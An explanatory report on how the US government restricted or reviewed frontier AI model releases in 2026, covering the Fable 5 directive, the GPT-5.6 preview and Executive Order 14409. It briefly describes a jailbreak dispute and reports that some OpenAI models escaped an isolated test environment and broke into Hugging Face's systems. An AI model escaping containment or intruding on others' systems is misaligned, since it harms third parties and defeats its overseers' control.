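# Government scrutiny of the most advanced AI models: whether it is growing, and what it means for developers

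## The claim that government restriction has arrived, and how to test it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its day. A handful of companies build such models, and until 2026 the American ones largely decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. Government scrutiny covers any official demand to learn about a model, test it, approve it or limit it. Restriction is the part of scrutiny that delays, narrows or stops access. In May and June 2026, several American commentators concluded that their government had begun restricting models, and that companies now needed its approval before releasing their most advanced ones.

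Shakeel Hashim made the claim early, in *Government control of AI has begun*, an item in Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter on 1 May 2026. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House asked Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Officials seemed to fear that those capabilities would reach the wrong hands, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers and the government at once. Despite the unqualified headline, Hashim wrote that the government was "sort of" regulating deployment. It had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for deciding when to try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though doing so would have worsened its already bad relationship with the administration. Hashim quoted Dean Ball, a former AI adviser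 to the Trump administration, who called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Licensing normally means that a developer needs government permission to release a model, either at all or to certain users. Under de facto licensing, developers wait for permission even though no law requires it. Timothy B. Lee used the term in the title of *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, published on 29 June 2026. On 12 June, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lee asked whether this was special treatment for one company or a new policy for the industry. He thought the answer had come within two weeks, when The Information reported on the government's dealings with OpenAI over its new model, GPT-5.6.

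Ball made a fuller case on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary testing scheme. Ball argued at the time that the scheme would in practice be involuntary preapproval, and by late June considered that prediction correct. One major problem, Ball wrote, was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

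These statements are not fully independent. Hashim's best phrase came from Ball, who had a stake in the matter. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, and while Fable was still off the market he announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose model Lee described as waiting for approval. Ball may still be right, and he had already used the licensing label when the only company affected was a competitor of his future employer.

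Other readers of the same events saw much less change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, concluded that the June order broadly continued a voluntary approach, and the order expressly states that it creates no authority for mandatory licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the administration's deregulatory posture as "still firm", with limits that appear when a model crosses an alarming threshold of capability. Part of the disagreement arises because the Congressional Research Service was mainly interpreting the order's text, though it did mention the Anthropic suspension as a contrasting approach, while Ball was watching what happened to particular models.

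In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position in between. He agreed with most of Ball's diagnosis but expected the White House to let the models through after some delay, because refusing would hurt too much. His prediction soon came true for Fable. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

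### What counts as a frontier model

The word "frontier" describes a model relative to its rivals, so the models it covers keep changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In July 2023, when a group of companies made safety promises about models beyond the existing frontier, the models at that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, all of which developers have long since surpassed.

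A moving definition is awkward in law because a developer must know in advance whether a rule applies. Officials have also used different terms. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in 2023, referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, treats these terms as attempts to describe a similar class of systems, though not as synonyms.

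Lawmakers often use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for models. Executive Order 14409 instead uses a classified test of cyber skills to identify what it calls covered frontier models.

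Cost keeps the number of developers small. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK government expected the most capable models to come from the few companies with the necessary resources. Ball's June essay, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), explains that companies spend enormous sums on training and earn back a significant share in the few months before competitors catch up. A delay of several weeks therefore costs a developer substantial revenue, even if the government eventually approves the model. The small number of companies also makes informal control practical. Officials can affect much of frontier AI development in the US with a few letters and phone calls, which would not work in an industry with thousands of producers.

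### Five degrees of scrutiny

Government demands on developers differ a good deal in how far they reach into the decision to release a model. Five degrees cover most of what governments have done or proposed:

- Disclosure: California's S.B. 53 requires developers to disclose the basic steps they take to prevent catastrophic harm.
- Testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, has agreements with five companies to examine models before the public can use them.
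- Approval before release: in late June 2026, by Lee's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for the government's assent.
- Limits on who may use a model: on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to a set of American organisations, more than 100 in all.
- Withdrawal after release: the order of 12 June took Fable 5 away from people who were already using it.

Governments can skip steps on this list, so a more restrictive step does not always build on the ones before it. Ball, whom Zvi quoted, said that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the Fable dispute, so it is unclear how large a part the government's own specialists in testing models played in its most drastic action. They had at least some involvement, since Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported on 18 June that Chris Fall of CAISI was holding technical meetings in Washington.

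More scrutiny can also mean less restriction. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that Fable came back after Commerce's AI lab tested a new safety filter. Anthropic also accepted the conditions that it would search for weaknesses in its own security, work with officials on later releases and report cases of misuse. The company ended up under more scrutiny than before, but its customers had the model again. An official with no test results has little to go on except worry, so the safest choice for that official is to refuse. But a test can also give a government a reason to object that it would not otherwise have had. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone has said beforehand what result is good enough.

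Some narrow releases are the company's own decision. A company may have its own reasons for a staged release, in which it gives a model to a small group first and to the public later. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos when the White House asked it not to expand access, so the request did not create the restriction, though it may have prolonged it.

### American policy before April 2026

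Whether scrutiny is growing depends on the starting point, and American policy had already changed direction once. In 2023 there was a surprising amount of agreement that governments should act. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. In July seven companies accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

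The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the firm attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and to guard unreleased model weights, the trained parameters a thief would want. No company promised to wait for the government's consent. The White House nevertheless called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When eight more companies joined in September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

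That action came on 30 October 2023, in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial capacity for national defence, to collect information from companies developing or planning the most powerful models. They had to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it;
- who held the model weights, and the security around them;
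- the results of red-team tests, including any the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

A model met the definition if the underlying system could do serious damage, even if safeguards made the version on sale refuse dangerous requests.

The reporting section made disclosure compulsory but gave the Commerce Department no power to block a model's release, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. However, the order also asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

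Implementation was slow. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). It did not propose regular reports until September 2024, in its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

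President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and directed officials to find and undo anything from the Biden order that hindered that aim. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized "red tape and onerous regulation". In December, *Executive Order No. 14365* said that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", though it mainly targeted state regulation.

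The administration's approach to rules can fairly be called "hands-off", but government testing continued. The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, renaming it CAISI, and the Action Plan called for the government to be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The government was therefore already looking at some models before release, by agreement, when the change came after April 2026, but it had not yet told a company to keep a model from its customers.

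### Five tests of the claim

"Government control has begun" packs several assertions into one, and some could be true while others are false. Five questions separate them.

1. Do governments have the power to delay or stop a release? The power may come from a statute. Export controls, for instance, forbid companies to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreign persons without a licence. It may also be informal, like the White House's hold over Anthropic in April. An earlier LessWrong post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, argued that existing law already let a government take control of very advanced AI as a security technology, and that softer monitoring and steering would be relatively easy.

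2. Do they use it? The evidence to look for is a changed release: a model that arrived later, reached fewer people or disappeared because officials intervened. Speeches and draft orders do not qualify, and neither does a staged release that the company would have chosen anyway.

3. Does the use continue beyond one dispute? Anthropic was on bad terms with the administration well before June, and the Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the Fable order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", in the words Steptoe quotes. If interventions stop once that quarrel is over, commentators mistook a feud for a policy.

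4. Does it reach all leading developers? GPT-5.6 brought in a second company, which was enough for Lee's headline. It does not settle the position of Google, Meta or xAI, or of developers outside the United States. Open-weight models are a harder case still, because anyone can download their trained parameters and no government can then call them back.

5. Does it rest on binding law? Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, because one president can cancel another's executive order with a signature. An informal request is weaker again as a rule, though perhaps not as a restriction: it need not give the company a published standard to meet or a formal decision to challenge in court. A statute would bind the officials too, and the next administration would inherit it.

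Power and use are enough to show that restriction has happened. Showing that an era of restriction has begun also requires persistence and reach. Law is the least straightforward of the five, because developers can be restricted without it. A government could hold back every leading model for years through private requests. It could also pass a strict-sounding statute that requires only a published safety plan.

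## American interventions in model releases since April 2026

### The Mythos request

Early in 2026, Anthropic warned that Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it against important computer networks. Officials in Washington then grew steadily more worried, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks acknowledged that there was "some truth to it".

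Anthropic had not released Mythos to the general public, but had given selected organisations access through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The White House then asked it not to give access to more. According to Hashim, officials were worried about misuse and a shortage of computing power. Any large customer might have the second worry, which has little to do with whether the model was safe.

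The request had no clear end. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still tightly limiting access to Mythos in the second week of June, when it released a weaker version to the public. It is hard to know how many more organisations would have had Mythos by then without the request, so the case shows that officials were willing to ask but is weak evidence that the request had any effect.

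### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic built the weaker version, Fable 5, with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. It introduced Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which it continued to reserve for a small group. A few days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent it.

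Anthropic believed that the letter was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. People who defend computer systems make such requests every day. Officials presumably saw a danger because a model has to find flaws before it can fix them, and attackers also want to know where the flaws are.

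Anthropic disagreed, saying the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said this jailbreak was narrow. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of forbidden cyber skills, and nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Anthropic conceded that no developer could yet prevent narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make attacks narrow or expensive and to catch them quickly, partly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

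US government staff and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that examines models, were among those who tested Fable's safeguards before launch. The US government still cut off foreigners' access to the model within days of its release, so the testing did not protect Anthropic from intervention.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traces the export controls to a jailbreaking problem that Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had flagged. Industry and government had never agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify alarm, and one of Axios' sources thought an agreed scale might have prevented the episode. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He told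 reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

These sources are imperfect. Anthropic had a product to defend, and Stamos works for an AI security company and was judging the research second-hand. The government's side is missing because officials gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally. The directive looks disproportionate to the flaw based on public information, though officials may have known more than they told the company.

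### Why a rule about foreigners closed the models to everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Under its terms, every American could have kept using Fable. Anthropic nevertheless switched both models off for all customers and asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as quoted by the British broadcaster LBC.

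The rule depended on users' nationality, but a company can usually guess only a user's country from their network address, not their citizenship. An American in Paris could lawfully use Fable but might look like a foreign customer to Anthropic, while a French engineer in Chicago was barred but might look like a domestic one. Business customers are harder still to check, since an American bank with a single account may have thousands of foreign employees. Anthropic said that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it could hardly verify all their nationalities on a Friday evening. It said it cut everyone off "to ensure compliance". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, later advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

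A government can therefore cut off its own citizens' access to a model with an order that does not mention them. It is unclear whether officials foresaw this. If they wanted only to stop foreigners from using the model, they chose a rule that Anthropic could not quickly follow, and they left it in force for more than two weeks after seeing the result.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". That day the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable stayed offline although it was the weaker model, which suggests that capability was not the government's only concern. Officials may have cared most about who the users were, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the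 general public. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal, once Anthropic had added further safeguards.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. They cited security concerns and wanted the limit in place while the administration built its framework for testing models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had preemptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch.

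On Wednesday 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 organisations. Some could use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI software (Quartz, 2026).

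OpenAI was more cautious in public. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, but said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the partners are gives them much less control than letting them approve each one. Altman's message to staff is probably more accurate, since employees had to carry out the arrangement and OpenAI had less reason to soften it for them.

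OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, since it gave a reason of its own alongside the government's. It said publicly that the model did not cross its own risk threshold, but that it was choosing "a phased release" because there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools. Still, Altman described the arrangement to staff as "not our preferred long term model", and the company said publicly that such a process should not become the default. OpenAI might have held back some features or users out of caution, but it probably would not have let officials approve the list of customers unless it was under pressure.

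OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, so this case also helps show whether the June intervention was just a feud with Anthropic. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". If the source is right, the administration was applying a rough capability rule to whichever company next had such a model.

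Anthropic received a legal order after its launch, with no time to prepare, while OpenAI received a request before its launch, after weeks of talks, and never had to withdraw anything from customers. Good relations with the government may explain the difference. Timing may too, because it is easier to negotiate over a model that nobody is using yet. But early contact is not the whole explanation, since Anthropic had also worked with the government before launching Fable.

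CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a general release late on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July. That was 13 days after the preview began, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

### Whether the White House gave permission

On the day of that announcement, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. The White House objected to the phrase. In a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that any tests and meetings were voluntary.

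OpenAI gave a different account, saying it had received a green light from US government leadership (Fortune, 2026). Altman described on CNBC a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

Both sides could be telling the truth about different things. The official was right that no law required OpenAI to get permission, and that President Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. But the denial is hard to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanting to know that every relevant agency had approved the model, or with officials clearing customers one at a time. It also omits that Lutnick's department had just driven a rival's products off the market, which would have made it risky for any company to treat his concerns as optional.

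Each side also had something to gain from its version. The administration had promised not to license AI models and would not want to admit that it was doing so. Government approval helps a company reassure customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring a stock market listing at the time. OpenAI's actions are better evidence than either side's description. The government's handling of this one release was de facto licensing, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model, withheld it from most customers when officials asked, and sold it widely after they had finished testing.

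### Government selection of early users

A week after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations would get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Their partner lists now needed the government's approval under its Gold Eagle programme. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

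Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but the report is more believable because Altman's message about customer-by-customer approval describes the same practice three weeks earlier for a single model.

If the report was right, officials gained influence over who gets early access to a model, which a government can have even if it leaves the launch date entirely to the developer. An early user of a strong cyber model can find the holes in its own systems before attackers have a comparable tool. A bank or software company left off the list has to wait, and may never learn why. During the GPT-5.6 preview, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, had objected that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access", with no law, process or oversight.

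### Releases from August to December

The government had told OpenAI to wait in June, but the company initiated the next big delay itself. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

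The word "critical" comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- the model can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

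Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this category. In July, the company had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It used the time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous family.

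The government reviewed Astra too. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), noting that the process was voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) found this less reassuring than it sounded, because officials had no formal approval to withhold. That is legally correct, but officials had no more formal power over OpenAI in June, when they asked for a great deal, so the fact that they asked for no changes in September is still informative.

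OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers and admitted that this would also hinder some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted. From outside, the release looks much like the GPT-5.6 preview, which also went to trusted partners first, but OpenAI explained it differently. *Path to Astra* attributes the delay and the limits to OpenAI's own framework and mentions no government request. It is unclear whether officials had a say in which Daybreak organisations went first, as CNBC's report would suggest.

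The dates also don't show whether the review delayed OpenAI's launch. The company announced its slowdown 27 days before the launch, and the June order allows up to 30 days of government access before a release. Officials could have finished their review while OpenAI was still doing its own work. If the company had been ready in early August, the same review might have delayed the launch by a month.

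Later in September OpenAI cancelled another release, a new version of Astra, because it said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported that the decision was the company's own, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected GPT-6.1 to be delayed.

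On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with no preview period. Both were available the same day to paying ChatGPT users and to developers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI describes Astra as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also far more capable in cybersecurity, the area that had alarmed officials. It completed all 12 tests in UK AISI's most demanding cyber range, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The US government had held back GPT-5.6 Sol in June, yet subscribers got the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it was released in November.

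Officials may still have cared, but worried less about what a model can do and more about what its safeguards let customers do, and OpenAI had strengthened those safeguards considerably since June. The government also had months more experience and an incomplete testing framework. Still, if capabilities like those of Mythos were enough to trigger a staged release, as Axios' source suggested in June, GPT-6.2 Astra should have had one.

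Much less is public about the other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of GPT-6 Astra's launch. Willison recorded that by 3 September a benchmarking firm had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 above Astra. Fable 5.1 succeeds Fable 5, which the government drove off the market in June. Anthropic released it about two months after Fable 5 returned, which suggests that the directive did not impose a lasting ban on the Fable line. Launch coverage can't show whether officials examined these models before release.

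| When (2026) | Model | Government testing | Delay or limit | Who brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mythos | Unknown | No wider access | Anthropic, then the White House as well |
| 12 June–1 July | Fable 5 | Before launch and before its return | Off the market for 19 days | Commerce Department |
| 12–26 June | Mythos 5 | Unknown | Off the market for two weeks, then open to selected American organisations | Commerce Department |
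| 26 June–9 July | GPT-5.6 | Yes, by CAISI | About 20 partners for 13 days | White House |
| July | Early access to Anthropic and OpenAI models | Not applicable | Officials approved the partner lists, according to anonymous sources | The administration |
| 7 August–3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, with no changes requested | Slower development, then a staged release | OpenAI |
| By 3 September | Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 | Unknown | None known | Not applicable |
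| Late September | New version of Astra | Unknown | Release cancelled | OpenAI |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | UK AISI tested Astra, perhaps after release; US testing unknown | None known | Not applicable |

### What a handful of cases can show

Two cases show that the US government can hold back a frontier model and has done so with more than one company. In the case of the June directive, Anthropic published what it had received, an American official confirmed it, and customers around the world lost access to the models. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is nearly as strong, since OpenAI itself attributed the limited preview to a government request.

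The table is much weaker evidence of a trend. In order, its entries suggest that government restriction peaked in June and then faded: a forced withdrawal, a requested preview, a review with no demands, and a launch with no known limits. OpenAI itself caused every publicly explained delay since August. On this reading, the summer was an exception, and the administration improvised because it had no testing process, then stepped back once it had one.

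The same rows are also consistent with the government keeping its influence but having less need to use it. After what happened to Fable, companies had good reason to find problems before officials did. A developer that delays its own model, adds safeguards and volunteers for review gives the government little to object to. Altman said something close to this on CNBC in July: "You really want to be confident in your safety claims". Companies may now restrain themselves partly because they remember June. But the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI plenty of reason to be careful with Astra even without government pressure, and the public record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

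A much better test would be a model that its developer considers ready for release but officials do not. GPT-5.6 came close to this. No such disagreement has become public since July, and until one does, it is hard to say whether officials would still insist or whether a company would now refuse. Detailed cases from sources other than OpenAI would also help, since nearly everything known about the months after July comes from OpenAI.

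Most of these contacts were private, and many became public only through leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported the Mythos request, The Information reported Altman's memo, and CNBC cited two sources on the partner lists. The public doesn't learn of a request that a company quietly accepts and nobody leaks, so the number of known interventions is a minimum. Leaks can also exaggerate the government's influence, because a source may want the government to look more controlling, or a company more obedient, than it is.

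The quiet launches are the hardest to interpret. GPT-6.2 may have reached subscribers on its first day because officials had no interest in it, or because they had examined it for weeks and were satisfied. It may also have launched later than OpenAI wanted, without either side saying so. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know when each developer submitted its model, when officials finished reviewing it and what changes they requested. The White House does not plan to publish even the framework for these reviews.

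## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409 is the nearest thing the United States has to a written procedure for reviewing frontier models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department drove Fable 5 off the market. Much of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers other things, such as defending government computers and creating the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle. Section 3 only outlines the procedure for models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details with other parts of the government.

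### Section 3, step by step

The agencies first had to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order says the NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that wording lets the director set only the threshold. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis of the order, the director also decides whether each model is covered. That seems right, since the order names nobody else who could make that decision.

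The scheme applies to models based only on their cyber skill, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, had covered biological weapons too.

The choice of the NSA bothered some people who welcomed the order. Samuel Hammond, then a colleague of Dean Ball's, wanted CAISI to do the core work because it is a civilian body and more open about its methods. He worried that foreign customers would trust American models less if a spy agency had examined them first. Under the order, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult.

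The order then describes a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They could also work with officials to select the trusted partners who would use the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

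Finally, under subsection (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security's analysis points out that this conceded little, because the order invokes no specific statute and a president who imposed licensing without one would soon lose in court.

The denial is also limited to section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department claimed such an authority, over exports, when it acted against Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the order. The actions were at odds with the order's promises, but the order leaves export controls alone, so it does not forbid officials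 to use them.

### What the 30 days measure

The order lets the government have a covered model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Those partners then get their own period of early access, which has no time limit. Many accounts mistakenly describe the order as setting a 30-day government review before a model reaches the public.

If a developer hands over a covered model on 1 March and officials use all the time they are allowed, the first partners get it on 31 March. If the partner stage then lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public gets the model on 13 April, 43 days after the handover. If the partner stage lasts six months, the public waits until the end of September, without anyone breaking the order's terms. The NSA has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so the process could also start late.

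Just Security goes further and suggests that the government and a developer might never release a model to the public. This is possible under the order but unlikely for most models, because developers need the revenue. The closest real example is Mythos, which Anthropic still limited to selected organisations two months after it appeared, partly by its own choice.

Officials may have encouraged the mistake about the 30 days. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) summarises a White House fact sheet as giving the government and the trusted partners up to 30 days of early access before public release. If officials run the scheme that way, developers get better terms than the order offers, but they could not enforce those terms in court because the order gives them no enforceable rights.

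An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. President Trump called off its signing in May, saying he worried that it would be too burdensome. He then signed a text that Ball considered almost identical apart from the shorter period. According to Just Security, press reports treated the cut as critical to winning over sceptics in the industry. A 90-day period could use up most of the time a developer has before rivals catch up.

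David Sacks, who had resisted the earlier draft, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. They can if they finish their own safety work while officials examine the model. But the cut shortened only the government's review and did not limit how long the partners' stage could last.

Sacks also said that officials meant the scheme for models with a real jump in cyber capability, like Mythos, and not for every new version of an existing model. The order contains no such distinction. If officials apply one anyway, that might help explain why GPT-6.2, nominally an update to GPT-6, reached subscribers in November without a known preview.

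### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the benchmark had at first appeared to miss its deadline, but that the White House later said the framework was complete on schedule. The firm also noted that the White House did not disclose the framework's contents or who would do the reviewing.

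On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Gao reports that officials gave the details only to the companies at the meeting. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been quite final. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

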